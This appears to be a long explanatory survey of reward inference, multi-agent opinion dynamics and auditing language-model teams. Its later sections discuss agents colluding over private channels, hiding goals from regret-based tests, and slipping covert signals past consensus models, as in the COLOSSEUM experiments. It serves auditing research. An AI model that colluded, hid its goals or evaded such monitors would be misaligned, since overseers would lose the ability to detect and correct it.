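Coming home earns the agent 1 less reward now than staying away. But being at home is worth 2 more from the next step onwards, which a discount factor of 0.5 reduces to 1 now, so the agent is indifferent. It is indifferent about leaving home for the same reason.

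### Two discount factors, or two environments

The two explanations come apart if the discount factor changes. An auditor can sometimes arrange this, because a 10% chance that the task ends after each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The next table shows how often the agent chooses to be at home on the next step, wherever it is now:

| Discount factor | No preferences | Rewards from the table above |
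|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 69% |

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant can't be determined because it never affects a choice. Their condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that only requires calculating the rank of a matrix.

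The formula for f gives one version of the reward from the first environment and another from the second. The two must agree for every state and action, which provides one equation for each such pair. The unknowns are the values of the states in both environments, 2|S| of them if there are |S| states. For each action a, write the matrices

( I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ )

side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the probabilities of going from each state to each other state under that action. Stack these blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the example it is a 4 × 4 matrix, and its rank is 3 for any two different discount factors.

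Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells, where each move had some probability of leading to a random neighbouring cell. They could recover the reward up to a constant by observing two experts, one with this probability at 20% and the other at 40%. They could also do so by observing two experts with different discount factors on the same grid.

Different environments may not distinguish between objectives if the reward depends on where an action leads. Both papers assume that it depends only on the state and the action. Suppose moves now fail half of the time, with the discount factor still at 0.5. If the agent in the example earns 2 for trying to leave home, it will try 58% of the time, which distinguishes it from an agent with no preferences. If it earns 2 only when it gets out, and 1 when it fails, it will still try 50% of the time, as an agent with no preferences would.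 Those rewards are a case of reward shaping, which leaves behaviour the same in every environment with the same discount factor.

The agent must also have the same reward in both situations and adapt its policy to each. A deadline can replace the second environment, as it did for linear-quadratic games. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows the reward the agent receives at the end, changes in the agent's policy as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant.

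### Preferences about things an agent can't change

Some rewards remain hidden no matter how many environments an analyst tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any situation with an exogenous variable, which develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent may prefer sunshine, but if it can't affect the weather, its choices won't reveal that preference.

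An analyst may still be able to predict how an agent will behave in a new environment without recovering its true reward. Rolland and colleagues added random wind to a grid and observed experts under different distributions of wind direction. Experts beyond the fourth added no new information, and the recovered reward was still wrong. Yet an agent trained on that reward behaved optimally under a new wind distribution. They also give a rank condition for when this works. Roughly, it holds if watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

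Restricting the possible rewards can help too. In a model of a firm's investments, with productivity as the exogenous variable, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed. The reward became exactly identifiable once Rolland and colleagues assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, capital and investment. This gives the right answer only if the list is complete, which an auditor looking for an unintended goal has reason to doubt.

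### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

All these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, including its temperature λ. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged in every environment and at every discount factor, as does reversing the signs of both, so an analyst who doesn't know λ can't rule out either change. An agent with a negative λ tends to pick the worst action available. With rewards of −1, −2, 0 and 1, such an agent would move between home and away exactly as the original one does at every discount factor.

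Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They use "planner" to mean the process that turns a reward into a policy. Any behaviour has at least three explanations. The planner could be perfectly rational, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. It could have the opposite reward and do as badly as possible at it. Or it could ignore its reward and follow a fixed policy.

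These three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, because any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and these contain hardly anything else. The true explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe a person's desires and biases realistically. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

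This is less of a problem for an auditor who only wants predictions, because two explanations that agree about what an agent would do in every possible situation predict it equally well. It matters much more to someone who wants to help a person get what they want, because a helper who relied on the perverse explanation would pursue the opposite.

Auditors of AI systems can also use evidence that observers of people lack, namely how the agent was trained. Developers often use algorithms that make rewarded actions more likely, and it would be strange if this produced an agent that systematically minimised its reward. But knowing the training method doesn't settle every case. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit coloured spheres kept following its partner after the partner had started visiting them in the wrong order. We could say that it wanted to follow its partner, or that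 it wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and was very bad at noticing that it was losing reward. Brown and colleagues' test of alignment avoids this choice because it only measures how well the agent's behaviour scores on the intended reward.

### In games, behaviour reveals averages

With several agents, each agent's reward usually depends on what everyone does, but its policy describes only its own actions. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) study how this affects the feasible set, which for a game contains every combination of rewards under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium.

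One of their examples is a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They get 3 each if both choose stag, 1 each if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both always choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both always choosing hare. If an analyst sees only the stag equilibrium, the feasible set requires only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The rewards for both hunting hare can be anything. Under one feasible combination of rewards, stag is the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. Under another, choosing different animals becomes an equilibrium, which it wasn't in the original game.

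Softmax agents provide more information because they sometimes choose the worse option. Suppose one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other, who is less random, 89%. Let g be the gain from choosing stag when the partner does, and h the gain from choosing hare when the partner does. If the analyst knows both temperatures and knows that both hunters have the same payoffs, the odds of their choices give

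0.89g − 0.11h = 2.58

0.78g − 0.22h = 2.14

These equations correctly give g ≈ 3 and h ≈ 1, but they can't determine the four payoffs separately. The equations differ only because each hunter faces a different partner. If both hunters had been equally random, they would have chosen stag equally often, and the analyst would have had the same equation twice.

An agent's policy generally reveals only its reward averaged over the other agents' actions. Freihaut and Ramponi describe an exception in zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses. If each player's reward is the sum of a term for one player's action and a term for the other's, the rewards can be identified up to a constant. But in a single-round game with such rewards, neither player's best action depends on what the other does, so the exception excludes most cases where interaction matters.

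The averaging can even hide whether agents are cooperating. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails with probability one half. This is an equilibrium whether both want to match or one wants to match and the other wants to differ.

### How much data the feasible set needs

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many rounds of play an analyst must watch to estimate the whole feasible set of a two-player game. Every payoff table in the estimated set must be within ε of one in the true set, and vice versa.

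If the players are at an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount of data is always enough to determine the feasible set. Suppose a player has chosen option 2 in every round so far. If it never chooses option 1, option 1 could be much worse. But if it chooses option 1 once in a billion rounds on average, the two options must be equally good, because a player at an exact equilibrium never chooses a worse option. The feasible sets in these two cases are very different, but the recordings would almost certainly be identical for a very long time.

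The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses at all has at least some minimum probability. The analyst then needs enough rounds to see all those actions, and on top of that a number proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions each player has and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. It is also solvable if each player only comes within α of its best possible payoff, since a rare action no longer proves that two options are equal. For small ε, the required number is then proportional to

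(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. Learning from players who are ten times closer to a true equilibrium takes ten times as many. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors. However, more data only brings the estimated set closer to the true set, which always includes a table of all zeros.

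*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which only one payoff table fits the players' choices. It studies zero-sum games between softmax players and assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, the odds of their choices give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights, which are unique exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank d. Two players with 10 actions each have 100 payoffs but give only 18 equations, so the weights can be unique only if at most 18 features describe all 100 payoffs.

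If the condition holds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Otherwise, Liao and colleagues' method returns a set of possible weights, which approaches the true feasible set at the same rate.

### Agents that are still learning

These results are about players whose policies have stopped changing. Players that are still learning can reveal more, because each one's partner keeps changing its behaviour, and every change produces a new average.

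Suppose the second of the two players choosing heads or tails at random happens to drift to 60% heads. If the first wants to match, it will begin to choose heads more often. The second player's response then shows whether they are cooperating. If it also wants to match, both will move further toward heads, but if it wants to differ, it will move back toward tails and the first will follow. An analyst who observed the players only after they had settled at one half would see no difference between the two cases.

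According to Barbara and colleagues, Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) used learning behaviour to estimate how much bidders in online advertising auctions value what they are bidding for. They assumed that each bidder learns well enough to have no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as it would have done with the best single bid, given what its competitors actually bid. Each alternative bid then gives an inequality that the bidder's valuation must satisfy, even if the auction never reaches an equilibrium.

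But the analyst has to know something about how the agents learn. An agent that adapts slowly could look like one that is indifferent, and a change in policy might come from random exploration rather than a response to the other players. Barbara and colleagues leave the feasible sets of learning players to future work.

### One leader and two possible followers

An analyst who controls one of the agents can change its behaviour instead of waiting for it to drift. Suppose a leader plays each of two moves half of the time, and a follower who knows this chooses between options X and Y. Option Y always gives a payoff of 1. Option X gives one kind of follower a payoff of 4 against the leader's first move and 0 against its second. It gives another kind 1 against the first move and 3 against the second.

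Against the equal mix, X pays both kinds 2 on average, which is 1 more than Y. With a softmax at temperature 1, both therefore choose X with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%. Other leader policies separate them:

| Leader's policy | How often the 4-and-0 follower chooses X | How often the 1-and-3 follower chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 73% | 73% |
| Always the first move | 95% | 50% |
| Always the second move | 27% | 88% |

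The leader could usually tell which kind of follower it faces by playing its first move for ten rounds, but not by playing the equal mix, even for a million. If the leader always plays its first move, the 4-and-0 follower has a 62% chance of choosing X in all ten rounds, while the other has a 0.1% chance. A tiny change from the equal mix would be much less useful. If the leader played its first move 51% of the time, the two followers would choose X 73.9% and 72.7% of the time, and telling them apart would take thousands of rounds.

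The difference matters if the leader wants the follower to choose X. The leader should then always play its first move against the 4-and-0 follower and always play its second against the other. If the leader guesses wrong about which follower it faces, the follower chooses X 27% of the time instead of 95%, or 50% instead of 88%.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) judge an estimated reward by how much the leader loses by relying on it. The leader finds the policy that would be best if the estimate were right, and the loss is how much worse that policy does against the real follower than the best policy would. An estimate can therefore count as a success even if it is wrong in ways that don't matter to the leader.

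They prove that watching one fixed pair of policies isn't always enough even by this standard. For any mix the leader might play, they construct two followers that respond to it identically, by choosing between two options at random. One becomes more likely to choose the option the leader wants when the leader plays its first move more often, and the other when the leader plays it less often. A leader that sticks to the original mix can't be more than 50% sure of keeping its loss below a certain level, however long it watches. For followers with a temperature of 1 and a leader whose payoff is between 0 and 1, that level is about 0.08.

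### Choosing which move to try next

Trying different policies removes this obstacle, but learning still takes time. Bergerault and colleagues prove a limit for a game in which the leader has d moves and only one of them makes the follower slightly prefer the option that the leader wants. The leader has to divide its attempts among all the moves. Whatever method it uses, its average loss after K rounds is, for at least one of the possible followers, no less than

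(1/44) × R × √(d/K)

where R is the leader's largest possible reward. (The proof requires d to be at least 32 and K at least 4d.) With 32 moves and 3,200 rounds, this is about 0.2% of R, and halving it takes 12,800 rounds.

Their algorithm achieves the same K^(−1/2) rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the follower is a softmax agent with a known temperature. After an initial phase that tries a spread of leader policies, it repeats three steps:

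1. Find the weights that make the follower's choices so far most likely.
2. Using these weights, calculate how informative the follower's response to each possible leader policy would be about the weights that are still most uncertain, and play the most informative policy.
3. Record the follower's choice and add it to the data.

A policy is informative in this sense if it makes the follower choose between options with very different features and that choice is hard to predict. When the follower is almost certain what to do, its choice shows little about how strongly it prefers that option. The proof therefore requires exponentially more initial rounds as the follower becomes more decisive. In the main experiment, though, skipping these rounds made little difference.

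Choosing policies carefully helps most when few of them are informative. In one simulated game, only the first of the leader's moves affected the follower's payoffs. The algorithm quickly found that move, while methods that chose policies at random did worse, and the gap grew as Bergerault and colleagues added uninformative moves.

The algorithm also assumes that the follower thinks only about its payoff in the current round. A follower that knew the leader was learning about it could sometimes choose the worse option to hide what it wants.

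### Catching poachers

The main experiment simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a model based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers, as the leader, choose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poachers then choose a location. The poachers' true reward is the value of the animals there, reduced by up to two-thirds depending on how thoroughly the rangers cover that location. The algorithm is given the value and coverage of every location but has to learn the weights on value, coverage and their product.

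Bergerault and colleagues compared the active algorithm with two other methods that choose patrols. One picks a new random policy every round, and the other keeps one random policy throughout. They also tested three methods that observe how the poachers respond to a fixed policy that is already optimal for the rangers or part of an equilibrium. Averaged over 50 runs, the active algorithm did about as well as the best of the others or better. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers later switched to new objectives, such as protecting particular areas, and planned for them using the weights they had already learned.

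For the original objective, the best method that watches a fixed policy did nearly as well as the active algorithm. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because a single patrol policy over 23 possible locations gives 22 equations, and only three weights are unknown. Learning a separate payoff for every combination of patrol schedule and location would mean finding 529 unknowns from the same 22 equations.

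The simulated poachers also behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm picks informative patrols, but not whether it would work on real poachers, whose features and temperature nobody knows. Researchers who intervened similarly on a team of language models, for example by changing one agent's instructions, would face the same question of whether their assumed model of the other agents is right.

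Even a leader that tries every policy can't learn a follower's whole reward. If we add 100 to the 4-and-0 follower's reward whenever the leader plays its first move, the follower's choices stay the same against every leader policy, because X and Y gain equally. The follower now cares far more about what the leader does than about X and Y, but it can't act on that preference. Once the leader starts responding to the follower's past choices, the follower can influence the leader's moves. It may then give up X for many rounds to keep the leader on its first move, which we couldn't have predicted from the earlier experiments.

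## What can a Koopman model say about a group of language models?

An analyst usually converts a log of messages into numbers with an embedding, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors (lists of numbers). These numbers are the observables, so the choice of embedding limits what any later model can detect.

Suppose two selling agents exchange the messages "I'll list at $20" and "Fine, $20 for me too". A sentiment score would show only that both messages are mildly positive. A general-purpose embedding might place the second message close to "No, I won't match your $20", because the two share a topic and most of their important words. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific measure, which scores a post by its similarity to a text in favour of a position minus its similarity to a text against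 it. This works for debates on a known question, but it would miss anything the agents arranged about another subject.

*Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman, 2026) works out how embeddings fit into Koopman theory. A Koopman operator describes how a state leads to another state of the same kind. A composition operator doesn't require the two to be of the same kind, so it can describe a language model as a function from prompts to responses. Approximating it amounts to linear regression from the prompt's embedding to the response's, with the two embeddings as dictionaries. If the embeddings are poorly chosen, the result can show spectral pollution, where some of its eigenvalues or singular values come from the approximation and not from the system.

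Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on responses from people and four small language models, keeping 25 dimensions of each embedding. On average, the prompt explained about 68% of the variation in the response's dimensions for summaries, 56% for brainstorming and 53% for creative writing. A linear model with these embeddings can't capture the rest. Randomly paired prompts and responses gave 13%, which is about what 25 dimensions would explain by chance in 200 examples. The researchers leave interacting agents and randomness in the models' responses to future work.

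*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) uses DMD to model how a single model's internal activity changes from one layer to the next. That kind of Koopman model contains no interaction between agents.

### A deadline for agreement

*Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, by Nuzhat Khan and Indrakshi Dey, does model a group. Its agents are simulated. Each has a belief, a vector that stands in for the embedding of its latest message. In every round, an agent gives each agent it can hear, and itself, a weight proportional to

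exp(β × cosine similarity of the two beliefs)

and moves a fraction α of the way toward the weighted average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If β is 0, all neighbours count equally. If β is 4, a neighbour with the same belief counts about 3,000 times as much as one with the opposite belief.

Khan and Dey record several debates and subtract the group's mean belief from each agent's belief. They apply extended DMD with a dictionary that contains a constant, the centred beliefs and 40 to 60 random Fourier features. These features are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the beliefs, and enough of them can approximate many nonlinear functions.

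Without centring, the largest eigenvalue would be 1, because a group in full agreement stays that way. The analysis therefore concentrates on the second eigenvalue, λ₂, which is the factor by which the slowest disagreement shrinks in each round. Disagreement should fall below 5% of its initial level after

ln(1/0.05) / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. For agents A and B, who approached each other from 0 and 10, λ₂ is 0.6 and the formula gives 5.9. Their gap does fall below 5% at the sixth step.

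Khan and Dey tested such deadlines in 24 configurations with 8 to 32 agents and different values of α, β and link density. They calculated each deadline from 12 debates and compared it with the average number of rounds that 20 new debates took. The correlation between predicted and observed rounds was 0.93 on logarithmic scales. The deadline was long enough for the average debate in 23 of the 24 configurations, though individual debates could still overrun. Deadlines were typically twice as long as necessary, because the formula treats all the initial disagreement as if it were the kind that takes longest to resolve.

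A separate comparison on the same configurations included three simpler methods:

| Method | Correlation | Typical deadline divided by observed rounds | Deadline long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman model | 0.94 | 1.92 | 100% |
| Theory for plain averaging on the same network | 0.75 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Exponential curve fitted to past disagreement | 0.87 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Always five rounds | none | 0.23 | 4% |

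The fitted curve gave the most accurate predictions of how long a debate would take, with a typical error of 31% compared with 92% for the Koopman model. The curve's deadlines failed more often because they had no safety margin. Doubling them might have made them about as safe, but Khan and Dey don't report trying this.

The nonlinear part of the dictionary didn't help either. In a test on 12 configurations, plain DMD had a correlation of 0.87 and extended DMD had 0.85, and every deadline from either method was long enough. Khan and Dey explain that the simulated agents behave almost linearly when they are close to agreement. They expect nonlinear observables to matter more in debates with several competing answers or recurring cycles of criticism.

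Deadlines are least reliable when disagreement fades slowly. About ten debates are enough to estimate λ₂ to within a few hundredths, but the deadline is 42 rounds if λ₂ is 0.93, 59 if it is 0.95 and 99 if it is 0.97. When Khan and Dey set β to 6, they estimated λ₂ at 0.983, which gives a deadline of 175 rounds, yet no debate reached agreement within 200. They now withhold deadlines when λ₂ is this close to 1. The method also discards eigenvalues of 0.985 or more, assuming that they describe quantities that never change. A permanent disagreement is such a quantity, so the method could discard it and base the deadline on a disagreement that fades.

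### Stable agreement on the wrong answer

Khan and Dey also simulated 12 agents choosing among four answers, and gave 60% of the agents weak evidence for the correct one. From 15 debates, they estimated λ₂ at 0.881 and set a deadline of 24 rounds. In all 60 new debates, the majority's answer did not change from round 24 onward.

The majority was right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So in about a third of the debates, the certificate correctly guaranteed stable agreement on a wrong answer. The formula depends only on how fast disagreement shrinks, so it gives the same deadline whether the agents are converging on the truth, on a shared mistake or on a plan to deceive their users.

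### A map of the factions

The eigenvector for λ₂ shows which side of the slowest disagreement each agent is on. For A and B it is (1, −1), which puts them on opposite sides. In larger groups, Khan and Dey reduce each agent's entries to a single score and use its sign to assign the agent to one of two factions. If there are several slow modes, they choose the one that separates the agents most clearly.

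The method provides this map only when |λ₂| is above 0.9. Otherwise, disagreement halves in 6.6 rounds or fewer, and the method treats the group as having no lasting factions to explain. For the question-answering debates, where λ₂ was 0.881, it would have given a deadline but no map.

To test the map, Khan and Dey ran 60 debates in which 24 agents started in two factions with different beliefs and few links between them. In the 42 debates where λ₂ was above 0.9, the map assigned every agent to the correct faction. In the other 18, where the factions had quickly merged, the map did no better than chance.

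Simpler methods also found the factions. Grouping the agents by their first-round beliefs gave perfect accuracy, and dividing the communication network at its weakest point gave 98%. The Koopman method's advantage is its flag, because the other two methods split any group in half, even one whose factions have merged. However, an analyst could also check whether the groups' beliefs were still far apart in later rounds, and Khan and Dey don't compare their flag with that check. They also didn't derive their threshold of 0.9 from theory.

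### Agreement without influence

All these results come from the simulation, and Khan and Dey leave tests on live language models to future work. Experiments with real models suggest that agents can also come to agree for a reason the simulation doesn't include.

Probine and colleagues had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma3. They modelled an agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion and one fixed opinion shared by the whole group. Including the shared opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. A version in which agents ignored their neighbours predicted very well, and was the best version for several combinations of language model and topic.

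For Llama on gun control, the fitted weights were 0.67 for an agent's current opinion, 0.29 for the shared opinion, 0.04 for its initial opinion and 0.004 for its neighbours. If we leave out the two smallest weights, the difference between any two agents' opinions shrinks to 67% of its size at every step. Khan and Dey's formula would then predict agreement within eight steps, although no agent is influencing another. The same problem arose with the two agents heading for the same marker. Centring makes it harder to spot because it removes the movement of the group's average, which would have shown that all the agents were drifting toward the same opinion.

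The shared opinion might come from the models' training, but Probine and colleagues note that the prompts and the method of scoring posts could also contribute. They found little evidence that agents gave more weight to like-minded neighbours, though their experiments weren't well suited to measuring this. In Khan and Dey's simulation, that extra weight is a major reason factions stay apart.

Agents outside controlled experiments can also interact a great deal without influencing each other much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with more than two million registered AI agents. The agents wrote many posts and comments but barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Counting replies would therefore be a poor way to measure who influences whom there.

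In other groups, agents do influence each other substantially. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran over 10,000 groups of language-model agents, usually with 32 members, that exchanged messages about maths problems or political statements. In their model, a version of the Ising model, each agent has its own leaning toward one of two answers and tends to choose the answer that puts it under less social pressure from its friendly and unfriendly connections. Given only the initial opinions, the model predicted individual agents' later opinions on new questions better than standard baselines did. It also worked on kinds of networks it hadn't been fitted to.

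Unlike Khan and Dey's certificate, this model separates an agent's own leaning from the influence of its neighbours. Agents with the correct answer to a maths problem influenced their neighbours most, and discussion improved accuracy on average. On political statements, discussion often moved groups to the right, which a designer might not have intended. The agents behave as if they were reducing social pressure, but that doesn't show it is their objective, any more than similar behaviour shows that the atoms in the original Ising model have one. In the experiment, agents saw only the latest messages in each round, so agents with longer memories might be harder to predict.

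Even when influence is strong, a large group's agreement may rest on very few opinions. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the messages an agent is exposed to from those that influence it. In their model, an agent scores each source by multiplying its exposure to that source by the source's prominence. It then raises the scores to the power 1/w, where w is the width of the agent's attention, and rescales them to add up to 1. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top source gets 39% of the influence when w is 3 and 81% when w is 0.3. Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and concentrates on the same pair of agents, the consensus is no more accurate than an average of eight independent opinions, however large the group. But they assume this formula for who influences whom, rather than estimating influence from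 what the agents do.

### Inferring influence from a log

Fitting an influence matrix to messages is possible, but the result can be unstable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five different language models discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. They converted every message to a sentiment score and used least squares to estimate the weight each model gave to itself and the others. In a second set-up, the prompts kept each agent's initial opinion in view, and the fitted equation included it too. Here are the weights for two of the agents:

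| Agent | Initial opinion kept in view | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Yes | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.42 |

The different prompts may have changed who influenced whom. But a 20-round discussion contains only 19 steps from one round to the next, and if opinions move together, their effects are hard to separate. Repeating each discussion would show how much the weights vary by chance. Probine and colleagues also gave every link its own weight, which improved the fit to the training data but hardly improved predictions of new discussions.

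Another approach, in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), avoids embeddings. It uses a language model to calculate how probable a speaker's next message is, with and without access to what another speaker said earlier. The difference measures influence in the same predictive sense as Granger causality. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, the asker's messages improved predictions of the other person's by 1.70 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 0.05 in the other direction. A high value doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, since even a refusal is easier to predict given the request. *CASPIAN* (2026) applies a related measure to the logs of language-model agents, including their use of tools and memory, to detect attacks that spread through a group.

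Similarity between messages is weaker evidence of influence. *The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025) links language models in a graph when the embeddings of their messages to each other are similar. These links have no direction, and two agents with the same instructions could be strongly linked without influencing each other.

A language model can also read the log and draw the graph itself. In Bakish, Dudai and colleagues' *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model links two steps when the later one reused work from the earlier one in a way connected with the group's failure. Another agent then follows the links backward and checks them against the log. With Opus-5, this method found the step that caused the failure in 55.2% of 125 logs, versus 46.4% when the same model read the raw log. On the benchmark's other set of logs, the method found the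 step in only 29.3%. These graphs trace how a mistake spread, but an agent with an unintended goal might complete its task without any visible failure.

Blocking a link between agents provides more direct evidence than reading about it. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stops one agent's messages from reaching another, runs the system again with everything else the same, and measures the change in task score. Language models' responses are usually somewhat random, so an auditor would need several runs to be confident that a small change came from the missing messages.

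### What a lasting faction could mean

Suppose an auditor applies Khan and Dey's method to 20 real agents and finds a λ₂ of 0.95, with six agents on one side. Those six may be pursuing an objective of their own. Or they may have read different documents, run on a different language model, or have few links to the other agents. Factions lasted in Khan and Dey's simulation even though every agent followed the same averaging rule and none had an objective.

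The absence of a faction would not be reassuring either, because if all 20 agents were colluding, they might agree at once. Agents could also collude about something that has little to do with the debate. Khan and Dey found that sending only 8 of the 32 coordinates of each message left the final consensus almost unchanged. A private signal in the other 24 coordinates would therefore have little effect on the consensus, and a model of how the group reaches agreement would probably not reveal it.

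The map would still give the auditor a reason to look at those six agents first. The auditor could give them the same documents as the others to see whether the split came from different information, and add links between the factions to see whether it came from a lack of contact. If the six still kept their position, and ran on the same language model as the rest, the auditor would have better grounds to test them for collusion.

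## How are multi-agent AI systems audited for unintended goals?

Auditors of AI systems usually compare a team's actions with its designers' written objective, read the agents' messages, or examine the internal activity of their language models, rather than fit a model of how the agents interact. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two approaches to test for collusion, in which some members of a cooperative team coordinate to pursue a goal of their own.

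In one of the three settings, six agents choose software tickets. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. They discuss who should do what, then each claims one ticket or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the cost of the work and with duplicate claims. The other settings involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Because each setting has a formula for the joint objective, an auditor can calculate what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently.

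### What regret measures

The basic measure is regret, the best achievable score minus the score the team achieved. If the best score is too hard to calculate, Nakamura and colleagues use the team's score in normal operation instead. They call a group of agents collusive if its choices cause regret of at least a threshold Δ. This test is similar to Brown and colleagues' alignment test, which also measures only how far behaviour falls short of the intended objective.

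Nakamura and colleagues describe a colluding agent as maximising

(1 − λ) × intended objective + λ × hidden objective

where λ is 0 for a loyal agent and 1 for one that ignores the team's goal. The agents don't calculate λ. It is the auditor's way of describing how strongly a hidden goal influences them.

Suppose two agents choose between two plans for their team. Plan 1 earns the team 12 points, including 5 for the pair, and plan 2 earns the team 10, including 8 for the pair. If the pair secretly puts weight λ on its own share and 1 − λ on the team's total, it values plan 1 at 12 − 7λ and plan 2 at 10 − 2λ, so it chooses plan 2 when λ is above 0.4. The regret, meaning the points the team loses by not following the best plan, is then 2 whether λ is 0.5 or 1. A pair with λ = 0.3 chooses plan 1, so it causes no regret and passes a regret-based test, just as a loyal pair would.

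Passing is therefore weak evidence that a team has no hidden goal, because the goal may not have been worth pursuing in the situations tested. An auditor could add situations where it is more worth pursuing. If plan 2 gave the pair all 10 points, the pair would choose it whenever λ was above 0.29, so the pair with λ = 0.3 would now fail. But to design this test, the auditor has to guess what the pair wants.

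Failing is stronger evidence, since one large and repeatable loss shows that the team isn't reliably doing what its designers wanted, but it doesn't show why. The pair would also choose plan 2 if it had miscalculated the totals, or if it were secretly trying to minimise the other agents' share, which falls from 7 points to 2. Auditors can check for incompetence by giving the same agents an equally difficult task in which the suspected and intended goals call for the same choice. If the agents do well on that task and badly only when the goals conflict, a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

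The hospital experiments show that total regret can fail to reveal agents that favor their own group. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to benefit their group without reducing the overall score. When the group included the agent that controls shared supplies, it usually did better than the other agents, yet total regret was between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for loyal teams. Groups told to cause as much damage as possible raised total regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 if they included the supply agent.

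To detect this kind of favouritism, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. They average this missed gain over the agents outside the group and subtract the average for its members. The difference is called the coalition advantage, and it is positive when the members made better choices for themselves than the others did. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, so the advantage is zero even if the rewards are very unequal.

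### Adding a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 language models by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The instructions did not otherwise change, and nothing suggested that the two should collude. In a second version, the instructions told the pair to maximise its combined reward. Another language model then read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many models had higher scores than the same model without a private channel:

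| Condition | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction to collude | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is close to what chance would produce, because about half of the models should show some increase even if the channel has no effect. Nakamura and colleagues also found no significant change in coalition advantage in their statistical test. The channel alone raised the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but the average change in coalition advantage was 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on it. In a follow-up with 50 runs, one model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant increase in both, but they had chosen it because its advantage was high in the first experiment.

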